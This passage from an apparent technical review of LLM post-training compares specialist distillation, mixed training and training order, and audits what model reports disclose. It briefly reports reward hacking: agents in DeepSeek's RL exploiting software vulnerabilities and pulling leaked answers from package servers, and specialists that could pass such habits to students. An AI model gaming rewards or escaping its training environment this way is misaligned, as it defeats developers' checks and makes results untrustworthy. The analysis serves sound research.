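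V3.2's training was also less mixed than its single stage suggests. Before that stage, DeepSeek trained specialist models for mathematics, programming, tool use and other domains, each with large-scale reinforcement learning, and used their outputs to train the final model. The framework also covered writing and general questions, so V3.2 had probably absorbed some preference training from a specialist's responses before its own mixed stage began. DeepSeek says that the final model started that stage only slightly behind the specialists and then closed the gap, but gives no scores for this. The mixed stage may have been easier than teaching every skill from the beginning, and a developer who skipped the specialists might see much more interference between tasks.

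## Does training separate specialists remove the question of order?

Training specialists separately removes part of the question. Each specialist starts from the same SFT model and learns from its own reward. One student then learns from all the specialists, so the developer doesn't have to decide whether mathematics or chat comes first. But a specialist trained on preferences can pass on to the student habits it picked up by exploiting its reward. Some developers also run more reinforcement learning after combining the specialists, and then they do have to choose an order.

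DeepSeek-V3.2 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 learned from specialist models partway through a longer recipe. In 2026, several developers made learning from specialists the last stage of training. Most of them use on-policy distillation, which Qwen had used for its smaller Qwen3 models.

### How on-policy distillation works

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the version that the Chinese company Xiaomi uses. The student starts from the same SFT model as the specialists, and each training step has four parts:

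1. The trainer draws prompts from all the domains.
2. The student writes a response to each prompt.
3. The specialist for that prompt's domain reads the response and calculates, at every position, how likely it would have been to write each possible next token.
4. The trainer moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average over responses of } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_t, \qquad D_t = \sum_v p_S(v)\,\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

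Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the student's response, and $p_S(v)$ and $p_T(v)$ are the probabilities that the student and the specialist give to token $v$ at position $t$. $D_t$ is a KL divergence like the one in GRPO's penalty, but with the specialist as the reference model.

Suppose that only three tokens are possible at some point in a solution:

| Next token | Student | Specialist | log(specialist/student) |
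|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.69 |
| "but" | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.69 |
| "then" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The divergence is 0.6 × 0.69 − 0.3 × 0.69 = 0.21, and it reaches zero when the student's probabilities match the specialist's.

A real vocabulary can have over 100,000 tokens, so many developers use an estimate that takes less compute because it uses only the token the student wrote. They treat the last column of the table as that token's advantage. If the student writes "so", training makes "so" less likely in that context, and if it writes "but", training makes "but" more likely. Each token gets its own advantage, whereas GRPO gives every token in a response the same one. One response per prompt is also enough, because the trainer doesn't need to compare several responses to the same prompt.

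Developers disagree about whether the low-compute estimate of the divergence is good enough. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes it as noisy and often unstable, and DeepSeek computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary instead. Ma and colleagues found that the low-compute estimate did slightly better than a version that used the specialist's 64 most likely tokens.

That result may depend on the specialists closely resembling the student. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much stronger model from outside the recipe, the divergence per token started about five times as high. With the lower-compute estimate, the student scored 45.6 on AIME 2025, about the same as before distillation. With the 64-token version, training collapsed and the score fell to 0.9.

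### Which recipes train again after the merge?

Zhipu AI combined GLM-4.5's specialists by fine-tuning the base model on their responses, without on-policy distillation. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes one specialist each for reasoning, general chat and agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. The fine-tuning data contained millions of examples, and Zhipu used reward models to filter the responses that answered subjective questions.

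GLM-4.5's training ended with general RL. One part used about 5,000 prompts covering many subjects, with responses scored by generative judges and by a preference model that Zhipu had trained on human comparisons. Other parts dealt with following instructions, calling tools and correcting rare faults such as mixing languages. The preference reward therefore came late, as it did in R1, even though GLM-4.5's training began with separate specialists.

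For its successor, GLM-5, Zhipu went back to training one model in sequence. According to *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu ran reasoning RL, then agent RL, then general RL with rules, generative judges and learned reward models. The paper describes the learned reward models as efficient but easier to exploit than the judges. Zhipu added on-policy distillation as a final stage to recover skills lost in earlier stages, using the last checkpoints of those stages as teachers.

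The checkpoint from general RL is one of GLM-5's teachers, so the final stage can restore reasoning skills without discarding what the model learned about style. The student may also keep any unwanted behaviors from general RL. Zhipu's description of the final stage gives no scores from before and after it, so we don't know how much reasoning skill the model had lost or recovered.

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash has separate specialists for mathematics, general reasoning, safety, coding, search and tool use. For helpfulness and safety, a generative judge scored responses against rubrics and reference answers. By default, Xiaomi also keeps a reward in the merge itself. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives the advantage as

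$$\hat A_t = \log\frac{p_T(y_t)}{p_S(y_t)} + \alpha\,\hat A_{\text{reward}}$$

where $y_t$ is the token the student wrote and α sets the weight of the reward. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that the next version, MiMo-V2.5, keeps this term and adds a frozen copy of the student as a teacher for prompts on which the specialists might lead it astray.

DeepSeek-V4 replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of V3.2 with distillation from more than ten specialists. DeepSeek also stopped using preference models that output a single number. For tasks that a program can't easily check, the model being trained grades answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers. The pipeline DeepSeek describes starts with SFT, continues with reinforcement learning and ends with distillation. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) keeps this order and credits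 its gains almost entirely to better tasks and training environments.

Two smaller developers use no rewards when merging specialists into a student model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a student trained only to match twelve specialists. *Motif 3* (2026) describes switching off automatic grading while the student learns from seven specialists.

Other recipes continue with reinforcement learning after distillation. In slides for Lambert's course, Lambert and Timbers describe Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026) as closer to R1 than to DeepSeek-V4. Microsoft trained three specialists, fine-tuned a model on their outputs and then ran a final round of reinforcement learning. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes distillation from one larger model rather than from specialists. Its developers found that reinforcement learning worked better after distillation than directly after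 SFT.

| | Training before the merge | How the student learned | Reward during or after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | Three specialists | SFT on their outputs | General RL afterwards, partly with a preference model |
| GLM-5 | Reasoning, agent and general RL in sequence | Distillation from earlier checkpoints | None described |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Specialists in at least six areas | Distillation | Reward added during distillation |
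| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialists | Distillation | None described |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Three specialists | SFT on their outputs | Final round of reinforcement learning |

### What students gain and lose

Xiaomi tested MiMo-V2-Flash before and after the merge. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web.

| | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
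| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| ArenaHard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (the student itself) | 54.1 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |

The student matched its specialists on mathematics and code but gained less than a third of the available improvement on BrowseComp. Its creative writing score fell by 3.9 points.

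No specialist wrote better than the student did before the merge, so a weak teacher for writing is an unlikely cause. If Xiaomi used a copy of the student as the teacher for writing prompts, the divergence on those prompts would have started at zero, and minimizing it would have pulled the student back whenever it drifted. Training in the other domains, or the added reward, may have changed its writing anyway. Merging should prevent this kind of interference, although this is one result from a single run.

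Ma and colleagues made a more controlled comparison on a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Starting from the same SFT checkpoint, they trained specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software repair, then compared several ways of combining the three skills in one model. The last column shows the average share of the specialists' gains that each method achieved.

| | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | IFBench | SWE-bench Verified | Share of gains |
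|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 45.4 | 54.5 | 42.7 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Specialist in each domain | 54.8 | 63.7 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 100% |
| One domain after another | 48.5 | 61.9 | 77.1 | 47.8 | 78% |
| All domains mixed | 52.7 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 88% |
| SFT on specialists' outputs | 51.6 | 63.4 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 82% |
| On-policy distillation | 51.5 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 94% |

Training in sequence did worst of these methods, mainly because of its mathematics score. The order was instruction following, mathematics, then software, and mathematics accuracy fell during the software stage. Ma and colleagues tried no other order, so a different one might have done better. In Nemotron-Cascade, the software stage lowered the AIME 2025 score by only 0.4 points.

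The lead over mixed training is less convincing. On software repair, it is 1.6 points, or eight of the benchmark's 500 tasks, each attempted once, and chance could easily produce a gap that small. On the two AIME tests combined, the methods score almost the same.

Distillation also takes more training than it appears to, because the specialists must be trained first. Training the three specialists took roughly 500,000 responses. The student then caught up with the instruction-following specialist after about 25,000 responses in that domain, while mixed training needed 150,000 to 180,000 per domain to come close.

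A distilled student can get worse at problems outside its training prompts. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, trained specialists from Qwen3-8B on three sets of mathematics problems and distilled each one back into Qwen3-8B. On easier tests, the students averaged 97% of their teachers' scores. On harder competition problems, the students scored 8.6 points below the original Qwen3-8B, and the specialists scored 11.4 points below it. Distilling from several teachers at once led to a loss of 11.2 points, compared with 15.7 for mixed reinforcement learning.

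So distillation reduced the forgetting but didn't reverse it. Some of the forgetting seems to come from the teachers and some from the distillation itself. The student still lost 3.0 points when Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, a stronger teacher that also generally did better than the student on the hard problems. The loss disappeared only when they combined a better teacher with a wider range of prompts. Developers who rely on a final distillation stage to recover lost skills therefore need prompts that exercise those skills, including ordinary conversation.

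Combining skills was harder still. A student that learned code from one teacher and long documents from another improved at each separately, but did no better than the original model on questions about long code. Something similar could happen with reasoning and preferences. If a user wants a difficult proof explained gently to a beginner, the student has to combine what it learned from the mathematics and chat specialists, and neither may have provided examples of that combination.

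### Can a specialist pass on reward hacking?

The distillation loss measures only how closely the student matches the specialist, so it doesn't distinguish a useful skill from a bad habit. Suppose the writing specialist is a model like the one that put "galactic" in almost every story. At some point in a story, it gives the word a probability of 40%, while the student gives it 1%. If the student happens to write "galactic", the word's advantage is log 40, or about 3.7. That is five times the largest advantage in the three-token example above, but below the cap of 5 that Ma and colleagues use.

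Neither Ma and colleagues nor *Open-MOPD* (2026), an open recipe for the same method, tests for this danger. Both train their specialists in mathematics, code or software repair, and instruction following, all with checkable rewards. Their results support merging skills that a program can check, but provide little evidence about merging those skills with preferences.

Models can also learn bad habits from checkable rewards. DeepSeek reports that agents in V4.1-Flash's reinforcement learning often attempted reward hacking, sometimes by exploiting recently disclosed software vulnerabilities or getting leaked answers from package servers. DeepSeek blocked these attempts with stricter isolation. A specialist that had earned rewards this way could have passed the same behavior on to the student.

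Distillation has one advantage over training directly against a preference model. Once the student gives "galactic" the same 40% probability as the specialist, training stops pushing that probability up, however long the stage continues. Direct preference training has no such stopping point. The risk of overoptimization therefore depends mostly on how long the developer trained the specialist on preferences, and much less on how long the merge lasts. Xiaomi's added reward weakens this protection because it is meant to let the student surpass its teachers. If that reward comes from a judge on open-ended prompts, the student can also learn to exploit the judge more than its teacher does.

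Training separate specialists also makes it easier to keep preference training short, because the developer can stop the chat specialist after 300 steps and train the mathematics specialist for 3,000. If the chat specialist has exploited its reward, the developer can replace it with an earlier checkpoint and repeat only the merge. Ma and colleagues likewise say that a failed training run under their method affects one domain instead of the whole model.

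### Where order still matters

Developers still have to choose the order of training within each specialist. In tests on a smaller model, Zhipu found that starting reasoning RL with a tight limit on output length and raising it later reduced accuracy, and training at the full 64K limit didn't recover the loss. Starting at 64K worked better. Similar questions arise for a chat specialist, such as whether to train it to reason before training it on preferences.

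Merging the specialists replaces the choice of order with a choice of proportions. DeepSeek weights each specialist's divergence, typically by importance, and Ma and colleagues set the share of prompts from each domain. If writing prompts are rare or the writing specialist has a low weight, the student may lose some of its style in this stage, even though no domain is trained last.

Reinforcement learning after the merge brings back the question of order. GLM-4.5's general RL can damage reasoning in the same ways as R1's last 400 steps, and having trained separate specialists no longer protects against this unless the developer distils from them again. A final stage on checkable problems could instead weaken the style the student learned from a chat specialist.

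Repeating the whole cycle may avoid some of this. Ma and colleagues used their merged model as the starting point for new mathematics and instruction-following specialists, then distilled those back into it. The merged model's share of the original specialists' gains rose from 94% to 99%. Its software score fell only from 50.4 to 50.2, although the second round included no software training. According to Lambert and Timbers, NVIDIA also used two rounds for Nemotron 3 Ultra, with more than ten teachers for reasoning, code, mathematics and agent tasks.

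## What do controlled experiments show about order?

Experiments that hold the model and data fixed show that order can matter a great deal, but the better order differed between experiments. With one Qwen model, training on chat before mathematics gave slightly better results than the reverse. With a Llama model of similar size, training on chat first erased the chat gains. More consistently, preference training after mathematics training did little or no harm to mathematics performance, though none of these models reasoned at length.

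### Eight mixtures and four sequences

Yin and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts per run from three sources: competition mathematics, web questions from many fields (mostly science and engineering), and open-ended chat. A rule checked the mathematics answers, a small model compared web answers with a reference, and an 8B preference model could score any response. Each run used PPO without a KL penalty for 60 rounds of 1,024 responses, or 61,440 in total. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, HumanEval tests the ability to write short programs, and the AIME column averages scores from three years of the exam.

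| Prompts | Scorer | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Rule | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web | Answer-matching model | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Preference model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Preference model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
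| Half web, half chat | Answer-matching model for web, preference model for chat | 77.6 | 11.4 | 81.1 | 43.6 | 72.9 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Rule for mathematics, preference model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Preference model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Preference model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Preference training carried over to reasoning better than reasoning training carried over to chat. Chat training with the preference model raised MATH500 scores by 7.6 points, almost as much as the 8.2 points from rule-checked mathematics training. Mathematics training produced an AlpacaEval score of 29.9, less than half the score from chat training.

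Much of this transfer may come from starting with a base model. A quarter of the base model's ArenaHard responses hit the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% after mathematics training, so almost any training that taught the model to finish an answer would have improved its chat score. Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained to answer users. Training on rule-checked mathematics raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat training raised it to 35.1.

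All eight set-ups test mixture, not sequence. Four further runs test sequence, with each stage as long as a whole run in the table above:

| | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, then chat | 83.2 | 14.7 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 80.4 | 13.2 | 80.5 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Web, then chat | 80.0 | 14.2 | 82.3 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
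| Chat, then web | 79.6 | 12.2 | 85.4 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

The late preference stage raised the mathematics-trained model's MATH500 score from 79.8 to 83.2, even though it lasted as long as the mathematics stage and had no KL penalty. AlpacaEval scores, however, were higher when chat training came first, by 3.4 points in one pair and 10.3 in the other.

Yin and colleagues repeated only one of their set-ups, the half-and-half mixture with the preference model scoring everything. The two runs differed by 2.0 points on MATH500 and 1.5 on both AIME and AlpacaEval, so the mathematics differences between the orders could be mostly noise. The 10.3-point gap between the orders on AlpacaEval is less likely to be noise. But the chat-only run's AlpacaEval score rose from 45.1 to 61.2 in its last 20 rounds, so when a run stops may matter as much as the order of its stages.

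The sequences also had twice as much training as the mixtures, which makes any comparison between the two groups unfair to mixing.

### One result from start to finish

Cai and colleagues compared the two orders on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. Each stage made two passes over about 8,500 mathematics problems or 7,500 chat prompts, with eight responses per prompt. The mathematics score below averages three tests. The chat score averages AlpacaEval, a creative-writing test and WildBench, in which a judge compares responses to requests from real users and scores the comparison from −100 to 100.

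| | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| After mathematics | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| After mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| After chat | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| After chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 |

Putting chat last caused less forgetting. The chat stage lowered the first model's mathematics score by 1.3 points, while the mathematics stage lowered the second model's chat score by 6.9 points.

Training on chat first caused less rigidity. The model trained on mathematics first ended 9.6 points behind the chat-only model in chat, while the model trained on chat first ended only 0.9 points behind the mathematics-only model in mathematics. (The paper's text gives the second gap as 1.3, but its full results give 0.9.) Although the chat-first model forgot more during training, it finished ahead of the mathematics-first model by 0.4 points in mathematics and 2.7 in chat.

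The chat-first order's lead in chat comes entirely from AlpacaEval, where it scored 46.8 and chat last scored 35.4. The two orders nearly tied on WildBench, and chat last scored higher on creative writing, 43.9 to 40.1. Cai and colleagues conclude that training should start with domains that keep a model's outputs varied, such as chat. They report one run per order, and a more cautious reading is that the two orders were about equally good for this model.

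On Llama-3.1-8B, the two orders gave very different results. Training on chat last gave scores of 32.1 in mathematics and 31.0 in chat, while training on chat first gave 36.0 and −0.1. The WildBench score was 25.7 with chat last and −35.0 with chat first. A developer who had tested only the Qwen model could have picked the order that gave the Llama model much worse chat scores.

The length of the second stage matters too. Cai and colleagues gave another Qwen model four passes over the chat prompts, which took its chat score to 50.7. Two passes of mathematics then lowered that score to 47.2, and four lowered it to 40.3. The extra passes didn't improve the mathematics score either, which was 61.6 after two passes and 60.0 after four. This suggests that recipes that put preferences first may lose chat performance if they then run reasoning RL for a long time, although Nemotron-Cascade kept most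 of its early ArenaHard gain.

Some of the apparent forgetting may be a loss of formatting. Cai and colleagues trained a Qwen model on chat, then mathematics, then instruction following, and it scored 59.9 in mathematics. When they swapped the first two stages, it scored 0.9. A model is unlikely to forget almost all of its school arithmetic that quickly, so it may have stopped writing answers in a form the tests could parse. In a separate experiment, mathematics scores fell drastically during chat training unless the earlier mathematics stage had enforced a strict output format.

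### The case for writing last

In *Omni-Thinker*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recommend the opposite order. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on code, mathematics, general questions and creative writing. Programs scored the responses for the first three. For creative writing, a generative judge compared each response with a reference and gave 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

Four tasks can be ordered in 24 ways. To avoid testing every order, Li and colleagues first trained the starting model on each task separately and measured the effect on the other three. They then assumed that training on a task would multiply each of the other scores by the same factor wherever it came in the sequence, and would always bring the model to the same score on the task itself. For example, training on general questions lowered the writing score from 74.2 to 63.0, a factor of 0.85, while training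 on writing alone raised it to 78.3. If general questions followed writing, the predicted writing score would be 78.3 × 0.85, or about 66.5.

In symbols, if $a_j$ is the starting score on task $j$ and $a_{i\to j}$ the score on $j$ after training only on $i$, the predicted final score is

$$\log \hat a_j = \log a_{j\to j} + \sum_{i\text{ after }j} \log\frac{a_{i\to j}}{a_j}$$

The order they chose on this basis did better than mixing all four tasks in each batch:

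| | Mathematics | General questions | Code | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.5 | 41.5 | 29.6 | 74.2 |
| All four mixed | 54.8 | 48.8 | 32.1 | 83.0 |
| Code, mathematics, questions, writing | 60.4 | 52.2 | 35.4 | 84.2 |

The 5.6-point lead in mathematics depends heavily on one of the six tests, AMC23, which contributed 3.2 of those points with a score of 70.0 against 51.0.

The case for putting writing last is also narrower than a general case for training reasoning before preferences. Mathematics training left the writing score at 74.2, and code training lowered it only to 71.6. Training on general questions caused most of the drop. This method would therefore predict little harm from training writing early in a recipe with only mathematics, code and writing.

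Li and colleagues also used the test sets in part to choose the order. The three best orders predicted from transfer on the test sets all ended with writing. On the validation data, the top predicted order put writing second, and an order with writing first came fourth, almost tied with the leaders. They rejected the top validation order because of its expected effect on entropy.

The two groups disagree about the effects of entropy. Cai and colleagues think the higher entropy left by chat training helps later mathematics training. Li and colleagues also saw open-ended tasks raise entropy and mathematics lower it, but they think high entropy makes later factual training less accurate, while low entropy helps later writing training. They tested this by changing the sampling temperature. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.2 during training on general questions cut the score from 51.4 to 13.9. Lowering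 it from 1.0 to 0.1 during writing training raised the writing score from 78.3 to 82.5.

Both could be right, since a model needs some variety to discover better answers but too much makes its answers incoherent. Cai and colleagues started from base models and Li and colleagues from a finished chat model, so one group's models may have needed more variety and the other's less. However, changing the temperature only approximates the effect of an earlier training stage, and a jump to 1.2 may disrupt a model's answers much more than any chat training does.

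### Order matters without preferences too

Training order can affect scores even without a preference reward. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base only on tasks with checkable answers, using 5,000 problems per domain, eight responses to each and 15 passes. The model scored 83.3 on MATH500 and 40.8 on GPQA when trained on mathematics and then science, compared with 77.8 and 25.4 in the reverse order.

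The 15-point gap on GPQA is larger than most of the gaps between orders that include preference rewards. Answer format may again explain part of it. GPQA questions have four options, so 25.4 is about the score that guessing would produce. The science training had used only multiple-choice questions, and a later mathematics stage could have taught the model to give a number where the science test expected a letter.

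Yang and colleagues also trained on three domains. Training on logic, then mathematics, then science gave scores of 36.7 in science and 87.3 in logic. Training on science, then mathematics, then logic gave 27.0 in science and 63.8 in logic, so the logic score was much lower even though logic was trained on last. Mixing all three domains gave 40.0 in science and 95.4 in logic, but the mathematics score of 80.4 was below the 84.0 of the better sequence.

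*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares mixed training with merging separately trained models across mathematics, code, science, instruction following and agent tasks. It finds little interference between domains and some mutual benefit between those that need reasoning. It doesn't compare training orders, so it doesn't contradict the order effects that Yang and colleagues found.

Studies that mix checkable rewards with a preference model differ on whether mixing hurts chat. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, a Llama-3.1-8B model that reasons before answering scored 52.3 on AlpacaEval and 19.4 on MATH500 after chat training alone. Alternating batches of chat and mathematics lowered the AlpacaEval score to 39.0 and raised the MATH500 score to 24.0. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct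 with an online form of DPO on 100,000 mathematics prompts and 50,000 chat prompts. They found that mixing improved chat even compared with training on chat alone. Their larger set of prompts and different starting model could explain the disagreement.

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) proposes choosing domains during the run instead of fixing their order in advance. The method favours domains from which the model is still learning and whose updates point in a similar direction to those from other domains.

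### How the predictions held up

Chat training after mathematics produced large chat gains in both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. It changed Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score by −1.3 points and Qwen3-4B's MATH500 score by +3.4. These results match the prediction by supporters of a late preference stage that it would improve chat and leave mathematics nearly unchanged.

They also predicted that less of the same stage's benefit would remain if it came first. The Llama-3.1-8B results fit this prediction strongly, but the Qwen results don't. In all three pairs of Qwen runs that swapped the order of a chat stage and a mathematics or web-question stage, the model trained on chat first finished with the higher AlpacaEval score. ArenaHard and creative writing scores slightly favored training on chat second, so which order looks better can depend on the chat benchmark.

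None of these experiments ran a late preference stage long enough to show quality falling while the preference score rose. In the chat-only run by Yin and colleagues, the AlpacaEval score was still rising at the end. The results therefore don't show how long such a stage can safely last.

There is little sign that the same amount of mathematics training produces a higher final mathematics score when preference training comes first, although people who favour that order expected it. With chat first, the Qwen2.5-7B model scored 60.4, against 61.3 with no chat stage. Qwen3-4B scored 0.6 points higher on MATH500 with chat first, and 1.1 points lower on AIME. This isn't a fair test of NVIDIA's version of the argument, which was that preference training shortens reasoning that would otherwise hit the token limit. In the runs by Yin and colleagues, the median response to a MATH500 problem was about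 500 tokens, far below the training limit of 3,072.

Mixed training raised both kinds of score, as its supporters hoped, but it was rarely the best method. With the same number of steps, mixed training of Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.9 in mathematics and 38.0 in chat, slightly below both sequences on both measures. On Llama-3.1-8B it scored 34.1 and 23.4, between the two sequences. Its main advantage was that it avoided the worst results. When Cai and colleagues trained Qwen on three tasks, mixed training averaged 44.6 across all their tests, while the two sequences described above averaged 40.3 and 20.2.

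### From small models to large ones

The models in these experiments have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the runs with open-ended rewards capped training responses at about 3,000 or 4,000 tokens. A late preference stage can't damage long reasoning that a model never learned, so the late stages that did no harm here are weak evidence about R1 or Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

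Many of the runs also started from a base model, which tends to improve easily in its first stage of training, whatever kind that is. Yin and colleagues found that training on 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH500 score from 71.6 to 76.4, while 5,000 raised it only to 79.2. A production model usually gets those easy gains from SFT, before it is trained with either reward. Yin and colleagues repeated four of their single-stage runs on an 8B model and saw the same pattern of transfer, but didn't repeat the sequences at that size.

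These experiments probably understate forgetting because their stages were short. Yin and colleagues used 61,440 responses in each stage, while R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million. If chat quality keeps falling as the mathematics stage gets longer, as it did for Cai and colleagues, a full-scale recipe could lose much more of the gains from an early preference stage. But larger models might have less interference, which these experiments can't show.

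The results also provide little evidence about recipes that use DPO on fixed pairs, such as Tülu 3. Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO on responses generated in advance raised the AlpacaEval score from 27.3 to 53.2, while DPO on responses generated during training raised it to 83.1. A stage that changes the model less may leave less for later training to erase, but it may also do less to prepare the model for that training.

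The method from *Omni-Thinker* may be more useful to a large developer than the order it recommended. Four single-task runs are enough to predict the results of all 24 sequences, and a developer could make those runs on the actual model. But the method assumes that each task does the same damage wherever it comes in the sequence. Li and colleagues found that performance on general questions was worse than predicted after training on writing, so a developer would still need to test the two or three most promising orders with full training runs.

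## What do the reports leave out about their final stage?

All eight main reports give the order of their training stages, but most leave out details needed to repeat the final one. Only two include any measurement of reward hacking during that stage, and five don't explain how the developer decided when to stop. DeepSeek filled many of the gaps for R1 when it revised its paper for Nature, but it still hasn't disclosed how long the first RL stage lasted or how it chose 400 steps of preference rewards.

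### Eight final stages compared

In the table below, "stated" means a reader can find the information or calculate it from other figures, and "partly" means the information is incomplete or contradictory. "Prompts" is the number of prompts the stage used, and "mix" is the share of each type. The last column covers measurements of reward rising without a matching improvement, so "absent" doesn't rule out reward hacking.

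| Final stage | Order | Steps | Prompts | Mix | Reward and its data | Stopping rule | Scores before and after | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, second RL stage | Stated | Stated | Partly | Partly | Stated | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Qwen3, general RL | Stated | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly | Absent | Stated | Absent |
| Kimi k1.5, reasoning RL | Stated | Absent | Absent | Partly | Stated | Absent | Partly | Absent |
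| Tülu 3, rule-checked RL | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Partly | Stated | Stated |
| Llama-Nemotron 253B, preference RL | Stated | Stated | Partly | Stated | Stated | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B, software repair | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Absent | Stated | Absent |
| OLMo 3 Think, mixed RL | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Partly | Stated | Absent |
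| DeepSeek-V3.2, mixed RL | Stated | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Some of these marks are debatable. Kimi k1.5 gets "partly" for scores because Moonshot compares the full-length model with its shortened versions, but not k1.5 before and after reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 gets "stated" for reward hacking because Ai2 showed that runs with a weak KL penalty earned more training reward but tended to have lower benchmark averages. NVIDIA reported runs that collapsed when trained against a small preference model, but those runs tested preference training on an older model, not Nemotron-Cascade's final stage.

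The reports mostly document final stages with checkable tasks better than those that reward general appeal, partly because the checkable stages are easier to describe. Describing a set of 7,500 mathematics problems and an answer checker takes a few lines, whereas Qwen3's general RL covered more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. But complexity can't be the whole explanation, because Ai2 documents OLMo 3's last stage well even though it includes chat prompts scored by a judge.

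DeepSeek discloses less about V3.2's final stage than about R1's, even though V3.2 came out in December 2025, three months after the Nature paper on R1. For V3.2, DeepSeek says only that there were thousands of steps, without giving an exact number.

### The two versions of the R1 paper

The January 2025 preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* covers the final stage in one paragraph of about 200 words. It explains that rules scored the reasoning prompts and reward models scored the general ones, and it says which parts of a response the reward models read. On the data behind those models, it offers only that DeepSeek used a similar distribution of preference pairs and prompts to V3's. The version that Nature published in September 2025, together with its supplement, is much more specific:

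| | January 2025 preprint | Revised version and supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the second RL stage | Absent | 1,700 |
| Steps with preference rewards | Absent | The last 400 |
| Sampling temperature | Absent | 0.7 |
| How the rewards combine | Described in general terms | Formula |
| Helpfulness model's data | "Similar" to V3's | 66,000 pairs, with the judging prompt |
| Safety model's data | "Similar" to V3's | 106,000 labelled responses |
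| Prompts for general RL | Absent | 66,000 or 78,000 |
| Scores before the stage | Absent | Given for Dev3 |
| Reward hacking by the preference reward | Absent | One figure |
| Training cost | Absent | 41,000 GPU-hours for all of R1's training |
| Length of the first RL stage | "Until it achieves convergence" | Absent |

The missing step counts mattered most. For about eight months, someone trying to reproduce R1 from the preprint could reasonably have used preference rewards throughout the second RL stage. If they had guessed the stage's length correctly, they would have used those rewards for 1,700 steps instead of 400. They would also have had only a general warning about reward hacking. The preprint gives that risk as DeepSeek's reason for avoiding neural reward models in R1-Zero, but doesn't mention it in its account of the final stage.

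According to Scientific American, reviewers prompted DeepSeek to clarify the kinds of training data and the model's safety, among other details. It is less clear whether a reviewer also asked for the number of preference steps. Much of the added detail is probably due to peer review, especially since DeepSeek disclosed less again in the V3.2 report.

The revision made a few things less clear. The preprint says that the first RL stage ran until convergence, but the revision gives the stage's settings and omits this stopping rule. The preprint says that DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on the 800,000 examples for two epochs, while *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gives a single range, "2-3 epochs", for both this round of SFT and the cold start. With 804,745 examples in batches of 128, two epochs would take about 12,600 updates and three about 18,900.

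The supplement also describes both reward models as trained on ranked responses. According to the revised paper, only the helpfulness model was trained on comparisons, and the safety model was trained on responses labelled safe or unsafe. The paper's version is more detailed and probably correct. If so, someone rebuilding the safety model from the supplement alone would collect the wrong kind of data.

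### What DeepSeek still hasn't disclosed about R1

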